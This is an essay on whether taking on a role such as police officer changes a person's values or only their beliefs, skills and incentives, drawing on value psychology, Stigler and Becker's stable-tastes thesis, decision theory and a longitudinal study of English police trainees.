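# Whether Taking On a Role Changes What a Person Values or Only How They Pursue Fixed Values

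## The question and the terms it needs

People who take on a new role often start to choose differently. Police officers, soldiers, lawyers and bankers, for example, train for months or years and work among colleagues who already do the job. The role may change their values, or they may keep the same values and choose differently because they now know more, answer to a superior, or have new duties. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have all studied this difference, but they do not all mean the same thing by "values".

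Suppose that during a police recruit's first week at the academy, an instructor describes a nineteen-year-old who has climbed the fence of a closed park and is drinking there with friends. The recruit would send him home with a warning. A year later the recruit, now on patrol, finds another nineteen-year-old drinking in the same park and arrests him. The law allowed either course both times. According to eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Socialization of Police*, the occupation relies heavily on shaping its newcomers because the work leaves officers so much discretion.

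Several things could explain why the recruit now makes the arrest. They may have learned facts, such as that people who get a warning for this usually reoffend within the week. They may be obeying orders, since the sergeant wants arrests and notices who makes them. They may care about the same things as before, but in uniform they notice the broken fence, where a year ago they would have noticed the boy's frightened face. They may have acquired a new value, upholding the law for its own sake. Or they may always have been the sort of person who would make the arrest once it was their job, and joined the police partly for that reason.

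These explanations can mix, and on an ordinary shift they all lead to the same arrest. The officers would behave differently only if something else changed. An officer who had only learned facts would act differently after seeing new evidence that warnings work, and one who was following orders would act differently under a new sergeant. An officer with a new value would probably keep making the arrest in both cases, and might feel that value's influence off duty too.

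### Role, socialisation and value

A role is a social position, such as police officer or judge, that comes with expectations about how its holder should act. Someone can meet those expectations without agreeing with them.

Socialisation is the process by which training, colleagues and daily practice fit a person to a role. Definitions differ on whether it involves values. *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?* quotes Van Maanen and Schein's 1979 definition, which covers the "social knowledge and skills" that a role demands. A recruit could learn all of these without changing any of their values. Schein's essay in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, includes the group's "value system" among the things a new member learns. But a person can learn a value system without adopting it, as an anthropologist studying a village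 might, so this definition also leaves open whether socialisation changes what a person values.

A value is a lasting concern that guides a person's choices across many situations and ranks above or below their other concerns. This definition is close to that of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003) drew six features of values from earlier writing. Values are beliefs tied to feeling. They concern desirable goals. They apply beyond particular actions and situations, and people use them as standards for judging what others do. They have an order of importance. Almost any action serves some values and works against others, and the trade-off among them guides what a person does. Going to church, for example, may serve tradition and conformity but leave less room for pleasure and independence.

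The most important feature of values in the recruit's case is that they apply across situations. Schwartz uses this feature to distinguish values from norms and attitudes, which usually concern a specific action or object. A preference for arresting people who drink in closed parks is too narrow to be a value. If a value lies behind it, such as a concern for order, we would expect to see that value elsewhere in the recruit's life, in how they vote or what they let their children get away with.

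### Fundamental and derived preferences

Decision theorists usually work with a smaller unit, the preference, which is a comparison between two options. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023), a short book on how decision theory should treat people whose wants change, takes preferences to be mental states that cause choices. Many economists have instead used the word as shorthand for behaviour, so that preferring one thing to another just means never choosing the second when both are available. On that usage, the recruit's preference changed when the recruit's choices did, so there is little more to ask about the case.

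Strohmaier and Messerli explain their main distinction, between derived and fundamental preferences, with an example about lottery tickets. A friend holds a ticket in each hand and offers Anna either one, and she does not mind which she gets. Then she learns that the left-hand ticket has won this week's draw, and she wants that one. Her preference has changed, but only because she already wanted a winning ticket and now believes that the left one is it. A derived preference is one that a person holds because of another preference together with a belief, and it can change when the belief does. A fundamental preference does not rest on another preference and a belief in this way. Anna's wish for a winning ticket is presumably also derived from what she wants to do with the money, and so on until the chain reaches something that she simply likes or cares about.

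Strohmaier and Messerli argue that the chain of preferences must end, since a human mind cannot store infinitely many preferences, and a chain that loops back on itself justifies nothing. For example, it would be odd to explain a choice of philosophy over finance by a love of thought over money, and then explain that love by the wish to be a philosopher. The philosopher Richard Bradley, whom they discuss, is more doubtful. He points out that people want health and wealth, but not if these would provoke others to murder them, and that even a taste for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that a preference is fundamental as long as no other preference currently supports it, even though it may well change under different circumstances.

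It follows that information can change a fundamental preference too. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who reads in a letter that someone they loved has died, and who loses all taste for company. The news caused the change, but the person did not reason from a deeper preference that parties had become a poor way of getting what they wanted. Something similar could happen to a new officer who already knows that drunk drivers kill people but who, in the first month of night shifts, attends a crash that one caused. So if an officer changes after learning something, that does not by itself show that only derived preferences changed.

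An observer also cannot sort preferences by their content alone. Two believers may both want to do good and to obey God, but one obeys because they think God commands the good, while the other does good because they want above all to obey God. A single preference can also be of both kinds. A citizen may prefer democracy to authoritarian rule for its own sake and also because they think democracies are better at fighting corruption. Strohmaier and Messerli allow that the citizen has either one preference that would survive the loss of that belief about corruption, or two preferences with the same content. They regard the choice between these readings as partly a matter for psychology and do not need to settle it. Such mixed cases make roles harder to study. An officer might favour strict enforcement both for its own sake and because they believe it prevents crime. Evidence that it prevents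 no crime would then leave the officer's arrests unchanged, even if that belief had been part of the reason for them.

### Replacement, development and refinement

One classification separates three ways a person's values can change. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an older one on the same matter. For example, a recruit who thought mercy should decide what happens to petty offenders comes to think equal treatment should. In development, a person gains a value without giving any up. A nurse who has always cared about kindness starts to care about precision as well. In refinement, a person keeps a value but holds a more detailed version of it. A new judge may begin by thinking fairness means giving both sides the same hearing, and later decide it also requires giving the losing side reasons they can follow.

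Refinement is the hardest of the three to identify, because one can always reply that the judge only discovered what fairness had required all along. One test is whether the judge could have arrived at a different view of fairness. The same judge might have come to think of it mainly as treating like cases alike, or as making allowance for the side without a lawyer. It seems right to say the value changed if several views were possible and experience on the bench determined which one the judge reached. If only one was ever possible, the value was there from the start in an undeveloped form.

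All three differ from coerced behaviour. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint has not come to value generosity. A recruit who makes arrests only because the sergeant is watching, or to get through probation, is a milder case. The classification is also independent of the distinction between fundamental and derived values. A recruit might replace mercy with equal treatment because they now believe that officers show mercy mostly to people who look like them, in which case the recruit's deeper concern for the people they police could be unchanged.

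### How psychologists measure values

Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, which he derived from three requirements of human life: meeting the needs of the body, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive.

| Value | What it aims at | Part of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Openness to change |
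| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Holding back from what would upset others or break rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping to the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
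| Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of everyone, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The ten values form a circle, so universalism at the bottom of the table sits next to self-direction at the top. Neighbouring values share a motivation, while opposite values tend to conflict. Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, give the example of an employee whose superior asks for something the employee objects to. Complying serves conformity and security but goes against self-direction, and refusing does the reverse. Schwartz found evidence for the circle in samples from 67 countries. He and others have since divided the ten values into nineteen narrower ones, but researchers can still compute scores for the original ten.

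There are two main questionnaires for measuring values. *Basic Human Values* describes the Schwartz Value Survey, in which people rate 57 items, such as "equality" or "pleasure", as guiding principles in their own lives. Ratings run from 7 (supremely important) to 0 (not important), with −1 for anything opposed to their values. The other questionnaire consists of short portraits of imaginary people, each with a goal or wish, and respondents mark on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. The European Social Survey, which runs every two years, used 21 such portraits from 2002 and has now moved to a set of 20.

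Researchers then usually adjust the ratings, because some people call nearly everything important and others hardly anything. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the portrait scale, recommends subtracting each person's average across all the items from their score on each value. The result shows how much a value matters to someone compared with their other values, which is what guides behaviour according to Schwartz's theory. But Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a high average can mean that values of every kind guide the person more, and that subtracting it removes this information.

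The adjustment can also change a value's score when the respondent's rating of that value hasn't changed. Imagine a simplified questionnaire with one item for each of ten values. A respondent rates every item 4, so conformity gets an adjusted score of 0. A year later they give the same ratings, except that they lower stimulation and hedonism to 2. Their average falls to 3.6, and conformity's adjusted score rises to 0.4. Schwartz could fairly reply that conformity has become more important relative to the respondent's other values, but it would be wrong to read the new score as a growing attachment to rules.

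### What a changed score leaves open

Suppose a recruit's adjusted score and raw rating for conformity both rise over the first year of service. The biggest obstacle to reading this as a change in a fundamental preference is that the questionnaires do not separate ends from means. An earlier psychologist, Milton Rokeach, thought the two work differently, and the Schwartz Value Survey still lists desirable end-states separately from desirable ways of acting. Schwartz concluded from his own research that the distinction has "no substantive importance". That may be right for mapping which values go together across thousands of people, but the distinction matters when interpreting a single recruit's answers. The recruit might agree more strongly with a portrait of someone who never breaks rules only because a year of patrols has convinced them that breaking rules gets people hurt. As in the example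 of Anna's lottery ticket, that would not be a change in a fundamental preference.

Scores also change with circumstances. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, tested the new portraits in interviews with 21 people in Germany, including Ukrainian refugees. Several participants said they had changed since the war began and asked whether to answer as they were before the war or as they were now. One said that traditions "do not matter at the moment" because they were living in a foreign culture. It is hard to tell whether this person ranked tradition lower than before or just couldn't act on it for a while. The researchers added the word "now" to the instructions, which makes the answers clearer but ties them more closely to the respondent's present situation, and that situation may be unusual, as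 it is for a recruit halfway through probation.

People's value scores shift somewhat even when they take on no new role. Bardi and colleagues report that in groups going through no particular life change, scores taken a month apart correlate at about .90, and scores taken two years apart at about .60. Part of this shift is measurement error, and part may be real change unrelated to any role, so a before-and-after study of recruits needs a comparison group of similar people who never joined.

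Survey respondents may also claim values they do not hold. Schwartz replied that scores correlate with behaviour, including how people vote and which occupations they choose. In Finland and Israel, people with a stronger tendency to present themselves in a good light did not rate values as more important. This evidence is more reassuring for surveys of the general public than for surveys of recruits, who know which answers their department would like. The link with behaviour also cannot show whether a preference is fundamental, because derived preferences guide behaviour just as well.

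Asking people directly may not get much further. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, which draws much the same distinction, Eliezer Yudkowsky suspects that the two kinds of value feel alike from the inside. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to see that less crime is itself only a means to longer and happier lives. Yudkowsky's remedy is to ask people what they would do in hypothetical cases. The recruit could be asked to imagine a park where a warning keeps people away as reliably as an arrest. If the recruit would go back to giving warnings there, the preference for arrest was probably derived. If they would still arrest the boy, the reason could be a new value, but it could also be habit or the thought of what the sergeant would say.

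## How fixed values can produce new choices

An officer can switch from giving warnings to making arrests without coming to care about anything new. Decision theorists usually show how with the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Strohmaier and Messerli set out its three parts. An act is something a person can choose to do. A state is a fact about the world that they cannot choose and may be unsure of. A consequence is what they get from an act in a particular state. The person gives each consequence a utility, which is a number for how much they want it, and gives each state a probability. The expected utility of an act is then the average utility of its possible consequences, weighted by how probable they are:

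EU(act) = sum over all states of P(state) × U(consequence of the act in that state)

A rational person, according to this theory, chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

### The recruit's choice in numbers

Here are some invented numbers for the boy in the park. A new recruit values arresting him at −3, because it would give a teenager a miserable night and the recruit hours of paperwork. A warning is worth 0 if no harm follows, and −10 if the boy comes back, drinks more and gets hurt. The recruit puts the chance of harm at 0.2, so the expected utility of a warning is 0.2 × −10 + 0.8 × 0 = −2. That is higher than −3, so the recruit warns the boy and lets him go home.

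Suppose two recruits, Malik and Dunn, start with these numbers and both finish training as officers who make the arrest. Malik's instructors have convinced him that half of the people who get a warning come to harm. Dunn still thinks the chance of harm is 0.2, but she has spent a night in hospital with a boy who nearly died, and she now gives harm twice as much weight.

| | Chance of harm | Worth of harm | Warning | Arrest | Choice |
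|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before training | 0.2 | −10 | −2 | −3 | Warning |
| Malik, after training | 0.5 | −10 | −5 | −3 | Arrest |
| Dunn, after training | 0.2 | −20 | −4 | −3 | Arrest |
| Malik, on learning that the chance is 0.2 | 0.2 | −10 | −2 | −3 | Warning |
| Dunn, on hearing the same | 0.2 | −20 | −4 | −3 | Arrest |

Nobody could tell Malik and Dunn apart by watching them on patrol. They act differently only if both get good evidence that the chance of harm is 0.2. Malik then goes back to giving warnings, while Dunn, who already believed it was 0.2, keeps making arrests.

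To find out whether an officer's values changed, one has to restore the exact belief they started with, because evidence of a lower risk than that can bring back the old behaviour in almost anyone. A warning beats an arrest whenever the chance of harm times its size is less than 3, so Malik gives warnings when the chance is below 0.3 and Dunn when it is below 0.15. If the evidence put the chance at 0.1, Dunn would go back to warnings too, even though her values have changed.

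Arrest records could not distinguish the two officers either. An officer with Dunn's values who thinks a warned teenager has a 0.2 chance of getting hurt rates a warning at −4, and so does an officer with the old values who thinks the chance is 0.4. A researcher would have to measure the belief separately, for example by paying officers for accurate estimates of how many warned teenagers get hurt.

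Even Dunn may not have changed a fundamental preference, because "harm" covers both mild and severe injuries. Suppose a mild injury is worth −5 to her and a severe one −25. If she used to think a quarter of injuries were severe, harm was worth −10 on average. If the night in hospital convinced her that three-quarters are severe, it is now worth −20. On this description, her case is like Malik's, because she has learned something about injuries but still values each kind as she did before. Someone determined to argue that her values stayed fixed can nearly always look for a more detailed description like this one.

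Savage's theory also cannot directly represent an officer who values upholding the law for its own sake. It requires a consequence to have the same utility whichever act produced it, but this officer cares about the act itself. The usual fix is to add "and the law was upheld" to the consequence. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that such redescriptions often work, but warn that they can become unwieldy.

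### Stigler and Becker's stable tastes

Every change that a role seems to make in a person might be like Malik's. The best-known argument in that direction is in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, by the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977). The title is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", which people normally take to mean that an argument has to stop once it comes down to a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker proposed instead that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". On their reading, people don't argue about tastes for the same reason they don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

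This claim has two parts, that tastes are stable over time and that they are alike across people. Only stability bears directly on whether a role changes its holder's values. For example, a police force could consist entirely of people whose values are unusual but never change.

Stigler and Becker explained why people start and stop buying things without assuming that their tastes change. They argued that people do not want market goods for their own sake, but use them, along with time and skill, to produce what they do want, which they call commodities. Nobody buys or sells these commodities, but each has a "shadow price", the cost to a person of producing a little more of it. Stigler and Becker thought economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in income or in these prices, rather than by changes in tastes.

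Their first example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker write the listener's utility as U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else they want, and they never let this function change. What changes is how easily the listener produces M. In period j,

Mⱼ = M(tⱼ, Sⱼ)

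Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ)

Here t is the time spent listening, and S is the listener's "consumption capital", the trained ability to get something out of music. The second equation makes today's capital depend on past appreciation and on E, which stands for education and similar advantages. More capital makes each hour of listening more productive. The shadow price of a unit of appreciation is

πⱼ = w / MPⱼ − Aⱼ

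where w is the hourly wage the listener could have earned instead, MP is the extra appreciation from one more hour, and A is the value of the time that today's practice will save later on. If we ignore A, someone who could earn £20 an hour and gets two units of appreciation from an hour of Bach pays £10 a unit. After some years of practice an hour yields four units, and the price has halved. So the listener consumes more appreciation, just as they would buy more apples at half the price, and their taste for music is what it always was.

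In the model, the listener may spend less time on music as they get better at it, because three units now take 45 minutes where two used to take an hour. Exposure to music should also increase demand for it most at younger ages, because young people have longer to enjoy the skill and so more reason to practise than old people.

Past heroin use reduces the capital with which a person produces what Stigler and Becker call "euphoria", so each unit of euphoria takes more heroin than before. The user settles for less euphoria but may still take more of the drug. If one dose used to give ten units and now gives five, a user who cuts back only from ten units to eight needs 1.6 doses instead of one. Stigler and Becker conclude that people become addicted because their demand for euphoria responds so little to its price, whereas others had thought that addiction caused the weak response.

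In Stigler and Becker's account of fashion, the commodity people want is social distinction. A person's distinction is the sum of what their social surroundings provide and what they add themselves, for example by dressing well or choosing a prestigious occupation. When others take up a new style, a person who has not done so loses some distinction and must follow to get it back. So a constant wish for distinction leads people to change their clothes every few years. Stigler and Becker add that this explains where fashions occur. Goods need to be visible and fairly short-lived, so there are fashions in dress but none in car pistons, and more in furniture than in housing.

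### A skill learned on the job

Stigler and Becker describe the growth of music capital as a kind of "on-the-job" training, and their model also fits actual jobs well. Hale, a third recruit, starts with the same numbers as Malik and Dunn. His −3 for an arrest includes −1 for the boy's miserable night and −2 for four hours of paperwork, at −0.5 an hour. After a year, he can do the paperwork in one hour. An arrest is now worth −1.5 to him and a warning is still worth −2, so he makes the arrest.

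Hale's values and his beliefs about the boy have not changed since he arrived. Evidence that the chance of harm is 0.2 would make no difference to him, because he has always thought so. He looks just like Dunn in that respect, but what changed in Hale was his skill. He would probably go back to warnings if the department introduced new forms that nobody knew how to fill in.

Skills also make people slow to change back. Stigler and Becker point out that when circumstances change temporarily, it is usually not worth abandoning old skills or building new ones. When the change is permanent, older people adapt less than younger ones because they have fewer years left to benefit from new skills. Suppose a new chief wants officers to talk to people more and arrest them less. A veteran who keeps making as many arrests may be acting on principle, or he may be eighteen months from retirement and see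 no point in learning another way to do the job.

The model of fashion also applies to roles. A police recruit whose school friends admired anyone who got away with breaking rules now has colleagues who admire a good arrest. A new banker has colleagues who notice what watch someone wears. Either recruit or banker could behave quite differently within a year while still wanting only the respect they always wanted.

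### Objections to stable tastes

A model with fixed tastes can fit a change in behaviour without showing that tastes stayed fixed. In *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of how economists deal with unstable preferences, Jacobs (2016) explains why the fit is such weak evidence. Circumstances are never exactly the same, so an economist can reconcile any sequence of choices with stable preferences if those preferences are complex enough. Even if nothing observable has changed, the economist can suppose that something unobservable has, such as human capital.

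Jacobs quotes two other economists who made this complaint about Stigler and Becker specifically. Tyler Cowen saw little difference between saying that listening to music changes how well it relaxes a person and saying that it changes their taste for music. Joel Sobel objected that the modeller can freely choose the amount of capital, how it produces commodities, and even the commodities themselves.

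This criticism is right about the general thesis but too harsh on the particular models. They predict that fashions should be rarer in housing than in furniture, and that a tax on cigarettes will reduce smoking less if the addiction is harmful in Stigler and Becker's sense. Either prediction could have turned out false. But if one stable-taste model fails, its author can build another. Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof", and hoped that people would accept it because it was useful.

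Stigler and Becker also claimed that no other approach was remotely as general and powerful. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that this cannot be literally true, because a model in which preferences may change usually includes the fixed-preference model as a special case. Stigler and Becker must have meant that fixed tastes are simpler and avoid ad hoc assumptions. That is also doubtful, since they had to assume that euphoria capital exists and that the demand for euphoria has a convenient shape. Bradley, whom Strohmaier and Messerli quote, argues that the changes in belief needed to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc as changes in taste, and no better supported by evidence.

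*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) compares three ways to model a person who changes their mind. In classical conditioning, only the person's information changes. Jeffrey conditioning also allows changes in their prior beliefs, the background assumptions they use to interpret new information. Generalised conditioning allows their fundamental desires to change too. Stigler and Becker's method rules out changes in fundamental desires before looking at the case, whereas in Bradley's framework one can ask which of the three models is needed to describe a particular recruit.

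The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in work that Strohmaier and Messerli discuss, point out that a change driven by information must follow the rules of Bayesian learning. If Malik's choice changed only because his beliefs did, his beliefs would have to change in this way. When his probability that the boy in front of him will come to harm rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the odds go from one to four to even. By Bayes' rule, that takes evidence four times as likely if the boy will come to harm as if he will not. A few of the instructor's stories about warnings that went wrong would not be enough, since an instructor would have such stories to tell even if warnings were fairly safe.

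A Bayesian also cannot expect new evidence to shift their beliefs in a direction they can already predict. If Malik knew before he enrolled that the academy would move his probability to 0.5, and trusted that figure to be right, he should have held it already. Recruits who say on their first day that the job will harden them are therefore predicting something other than ordinary learning.

An economist can still maintain that values are fixed by describing the alternatives more finely, as with Dunn's mild and severe injuries. Dietrich and List object that this keeps the person's preferences constant but complicates the theory elsewhere, because the person must now have beliefs and preferences about a vast number of finely described outcomes, which is psychologically implausible.

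### Causes that are not information

In some cases it is hard to find new information that could have caused a person's preferences to change. Dietrich and List (2011) give four examples in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*: a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, a workaholic whose priorities change after an illness, a person whose body and tastes change with age, and a racist who gives up his racism after bonding with a new neighbour. They explain such changes as shifts in which features of the options motivate a person.

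Some of these examples are stronger than others. The racist may well have learned something, for instance that the neighbour is nothing like he had expected. The businessman is a better example, because he already knew that he would die one day and that other people were poor. Ageing is the best of the four, because people's hormones change without their having to learn anything.

Strohmaier and Messerli make a similar argument about the brain. If preferences are mental states, then whatever alters the nervous system can alter preferences without first changing beliefs. Heroin, brain damage and lack of sleep all alter the nervous system, and so do growing up and pregnancy, which are part of ordinary healthy life. They would be surprised if none of these changed a fundamental preference. Stigler and Becker could answer that tolerance to heroin is a change in the nervous system too, and that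 it is roughly what they meant by a shrinking stock of capital. So evidence that something affected the brain doesn't show that it changed what the person wants, since it may only have changed how much they get from a dose.

Addicts who check themselves into clinics are some evidence against the view that a person has one stable set of tastes. Several economists cited by Jacobs took these addicts to be in conflict with themselves. Becker replied in 1992 that people start using a drug without knowing how strongly it will hook them, so an addict may have made a reasonable gamble and lost. This explains why addicts regret having started, but it explains less well why someone who now knows exactly what the drug does to them would ask to be locked away from it.

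Training for a role can involve both kinds of cause. Soldiers in basic training and officers on night shifts lose sleep, sometimes for months, and both may see people die. This makes it more plausible that some of their fundamental preferences change, but we can't infer from it which ones change or whether the change lasts after they have rested.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* presents a broader case that preferences really do change. Researchers have successfully explained many changes in behaviour as changes in preference, for example through habit or imitation. Changes in the body also correlate with changes in behaviour, as blood sugar does with eating. Most people remember wanting different things as children. If preferences never changed, it would be hard to say what refining one's taste or restraining oneself means.

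Memory is probably the weakest of these four grounds. People learn a lot from experience without noticing, so, as Jacobs observes, they may be unable to tell whether new information or new preferences changed their behaviour. Someone who has unconsciously learned that warnings fail may feel only that they have become stricter, while someone who likes to think of themselves as consistent may look for facts to justify a new preference.

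### Values deep enough to explain anything

A defender of fixed values can explain an apparent change by appealing to a very general value, but the value may be too general to be useful. Perhaps the officer who has come to love order always wanted a meaningful life and has now found that keeping order gives him one. But if he had left the force after a month to run a youth club, we could have said the same about the youth club. Because this explanation fits whatever he does, it doesn't rule out any choice and can't help us predict what he will do.

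Very general values also do little to help people decide what to care about. An older officer who wants a recruit to see why fairness matters will talk about particular people the police treated badly and how that affected them. The recruit would learn much less from hearing that fairness is an effective route to a meaningful life.

People cannot foresee every situation they will meet. A recruit may never have considered whether to break down the door of a flat where someone has gone quiet, and it seems odd to say that the recruit already had a hidden value about doing so. This is another difficulty for the view that all of a person's values were present from the start.

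A reasonable answer is that nobody needs to have decided every case in advance. A chess player has never seen most of the positions that will come up, but wants to win in all of them. Similarly, a recruit's general wish to prevent suffering could apply to a door they never thought about. This works when the general value settles the new case, but often it does not. A recruit who hates violence might become an officer who avoids using force, or one who comes down hard on anybody who starts a fight. Either would be consistent with hating violence. The test for refinement is whether the value could have developed differently. By that test, if the recruit's first few months on patrol determine which kind of officer they become, the value has changed.

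A person's mind is bounded, so it is unlikely that all of their later values existed in finished form from the start. It does not follow that every new situation creates a new value.

### Fixed values as a method

None of this makes it a mistake to start by assuming that values are fixed, and the best defence of the assumption is practical. Stigler and Becker complain that people who explain a change in behaviour by a change in taste usually stop there and leave the rest to another discipline. They call such explanations "a convenient crutch". Someone who can't appeal to tastes has to keep looking for an explanation, and may find one in the paperwork, the sergeant or the reoffending figures.

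Explanations based on changes in price or income also lead to testable predictions. If the shadow price of something rises and nothing else changes, people should generally consume less of it, and an economist can check whether they do. Assuming only that tastes changed gives no such prediction, because consumption could then rise or fall.

Other economists have given different reasons for treating wants as fixed. Jacobs reports that Milton Friedman saw this mainly as a division of labour, in which psychologists study where wants come from and economists study what follows from them. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it doesn't help with a question about where wants come from. In 1973 Robert Michael and Becker argued that no social science had a good theory of how preferences form, so anyone who allowed them to change could explain any behaviour without learning anything from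 it. Jacobs thinks this argument is no longer defensible, since economists now have models of habit, status and emotion that predict when preferences should change and in which direction.

Strohmaier and Messerli are convinced that fundamental preferences change, but they still advise people who agree with them to consider explanations like Stigler and Becker's. Otherwise they might attribute fashion to fickle tastes and overlook the part social distinction plays. For roles, this suggests looking first for changes in belief, skill, reward and duty, and seriously considering a change in values if those don't explain the behavior. Anyone who says that an officer's values stayed fixed should also name the belief or skill that changed, and measure it by something other than arrest counts, such as how long Hale's paperwork takes.

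### Four tests for a changed value

Four questions help separate the possible explanations for a change in a person's choices. Does the change continue when the person's beliefs are correct? Does it continue after rewards and supervision end? Does it appear in other settings? Does it last after the person leaves the role?

Suppose an officer who has switched from warnings to arrests learns that the chance of harm is what they first thought. If they go back to warnings, they were probably making arrests because of a mistaken belief about harm. But the researcher has to correct all the relevant beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds. Some are about how likely an act is to bring about a result, as when a person prefers fluoride toothpaste because they think it prevents cavities. Others affect how good a result would be without making it any more likely. For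 example, how much someone wants to win a trip to Florida depends on the weather they expect there. An officer may know the correct chance of harm but still wrongly believe that a night in the cells leaves no mark on a teenager's record.

If the arrests continue after every correction, the officer may have a new value, but the cause could also be a skill like Hale's, pressure from the sergeant, or the officer's unspoken disbelief in the new figures. The test also misses some of the ways beliefs matter. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example of the letter about a death, the news directly changed a fundamental preference. If the letter turned out to be a mistake, the taste for parties might not return, and its return would not show that it had been a derived preference all along.

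A researcher can watch what officers do when arrests no longer help their careers and no superior will find out whether they made any. An officer who immediately stops making arrests was mostly complying. This is the best test for identifying the recruit who is only trying to get through probation, but it is hard to carry out because people are rarely sure that nobody is watching, and a reputation among colleagues still rewards arrests after a bonus stops. Officers who carry on may do so from habit, or because arrests have become easy for them. An officer who stops may still have acquired a new value that is too weak to outweigh the paperwork on its own.

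An officer who has come to value order should also care about it off duty, for example in what they complain about to the neighbours. A change that appears in several settings outside work is unlikely to be only a response to the sergeant. It could still be a change in belief rather than in values, because an officer who now believes that people who get away with small offences go on to commit larger ones will also believe it at home.

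A change that appears only within the role is harder to interpret. A judge may sincerely believe that judges should be impartial but see no reason to be impartial between her own children and other people's. Her value is about what judges should do, so a study of her family life would not detect it.

Officers who retire or change careers lose the salary, the sergeant, the uniform and the daily company of other officers all at once. Behavior that persists a few years later is better evidence of a lasting value than anything they did in the job. But beliefs and skills can also outlast the job, and former officers often keep their old friends. It helps to ask them about situations where police skills give no advantage, such as how a school should deal with a pupil who has broken a rule. If the change fades, the officer may never have held the value, or may have held it sincerely for twenty years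 and then changed again after leaving.

The four tests work better together than alone because each rules out a different explanation. Suppose an officer has accurate beliefs, gains nothing by being strict, is strict even where police training is no help, and stays strict for years after leaving the job. That officer probably has a real concern for order. But the tests can't show whether the job created that concern or the officer already had it, so the officer's values also need to be measured before they join.

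## People who choose roles that already fit their values

Police officers could share a set of values even if police work never changed anyone. People who care about order may be more likely to apply, and people who hate taking instructions may choose other work. Much of the evidence that seems to show socialisation fits this explanation equally well.

### Attraction, selection and attrition

In 1987 the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a cycle that makes an organisation's members more alike over time (summarised in Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, 2014, *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*). People apply to organisations that suit them (attraction), organisations hire the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and people who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Schneider used "selection" only for hiring, but all three steps sort people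 without changing them.

The steps may not be equally strong. *Do People Make the Place?*, an early test of attraction, studied people choosing between job offers from two organisations. Those who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in any other need measured. If that is typical, applicants sort themselves only roughly, and the rest of the sorting has to come from employers' hiring decisions and from resignations.

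A single survey of a profession cannot separate this cycle from socialisation. Suppose 40% of the public rank conformity highly, and 70% of a city's police officers do. Perhaps 70 of every 100 recruits already ranked it highly when they joined. Perhaps only 40 did, and another 30 came to do so on the job. Or perhaps 40 did, nobody changed, and 43 of the other 60 resigned, which leaves 40 conformists among 57 officers. A survey of serving officers would find about 70% in all three cases. Surveying new recruits as well would show how many ranked conformity highly when they joined. But if only 40% did, it could not show whether the share rose because officers changed or because some left. To find out, researchers have to follow the same people over time and record who resigns.

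The American sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler found in the 1960s that people with autonomy at work tended to value self-direction, while those without it tended to value conformity. Other researchers often cite this as evidence that work shapes values. But these early studies did not follow people over time, so, as Bardi and colleagues point out, people may have chosen their jobs because of their values. Someone who likes to make their own decisions will probably look for work that allows it, and may soon leave a job on an assembly line. Years of using one's own judgement may well also make a person value it more, and the early findings are consistent with both explanations.

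### Police trainees in their second week

Bardi and colleagues gave Schwartz's survey to trainees at an English police force in the second week of a two-year programme. By then the trainees had sworn an oath and collected their uniforms but had trained only in a classroom. The researchers repeated the survey nine months later, after the trainees had worked alongside experienced officers and been required to make arrests. They received 81 questionnaires the first time and 63 the second, but only 39 trainees completed both.

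The researchers compared these 39 trainees with 912 people of the same ages in the British part of the European Social Survey. The trainees already valued conformity (by 0.73) and power (by 0.56) more than the public did, and self-direction less (by 0.21), on a scale where 1 is the typical spread of one person's ratings across their own values. They also valued achievement more, and universalism and tradition less. The two groups answered different questionnaires based on the same theory, so differences in wording could explain part of any gap.

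Bardi and colleagues report an effect size of .07 for the three police values together, which they call small. They label it *d*, which normally means a difference in standard deviations, but the figure matches a different measure, the share of the variation in scores that is associated with being a trainee. That share is bound to be low when only 39 of 951 people are trainees, so the trainees may have differed from the others more than "small" suggests.

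Over the next nine months, none of the ten values changed significantly on average. Conformity fell slightly, self-direction rose slightly, and power did not change. If police work had shaped the trainees' values, conformity and power should have risen and self-direction should have fallen. So the trainees started making arrests without any visible rise in the values that fit making them, as we would expect if fixed values can produce new choices.

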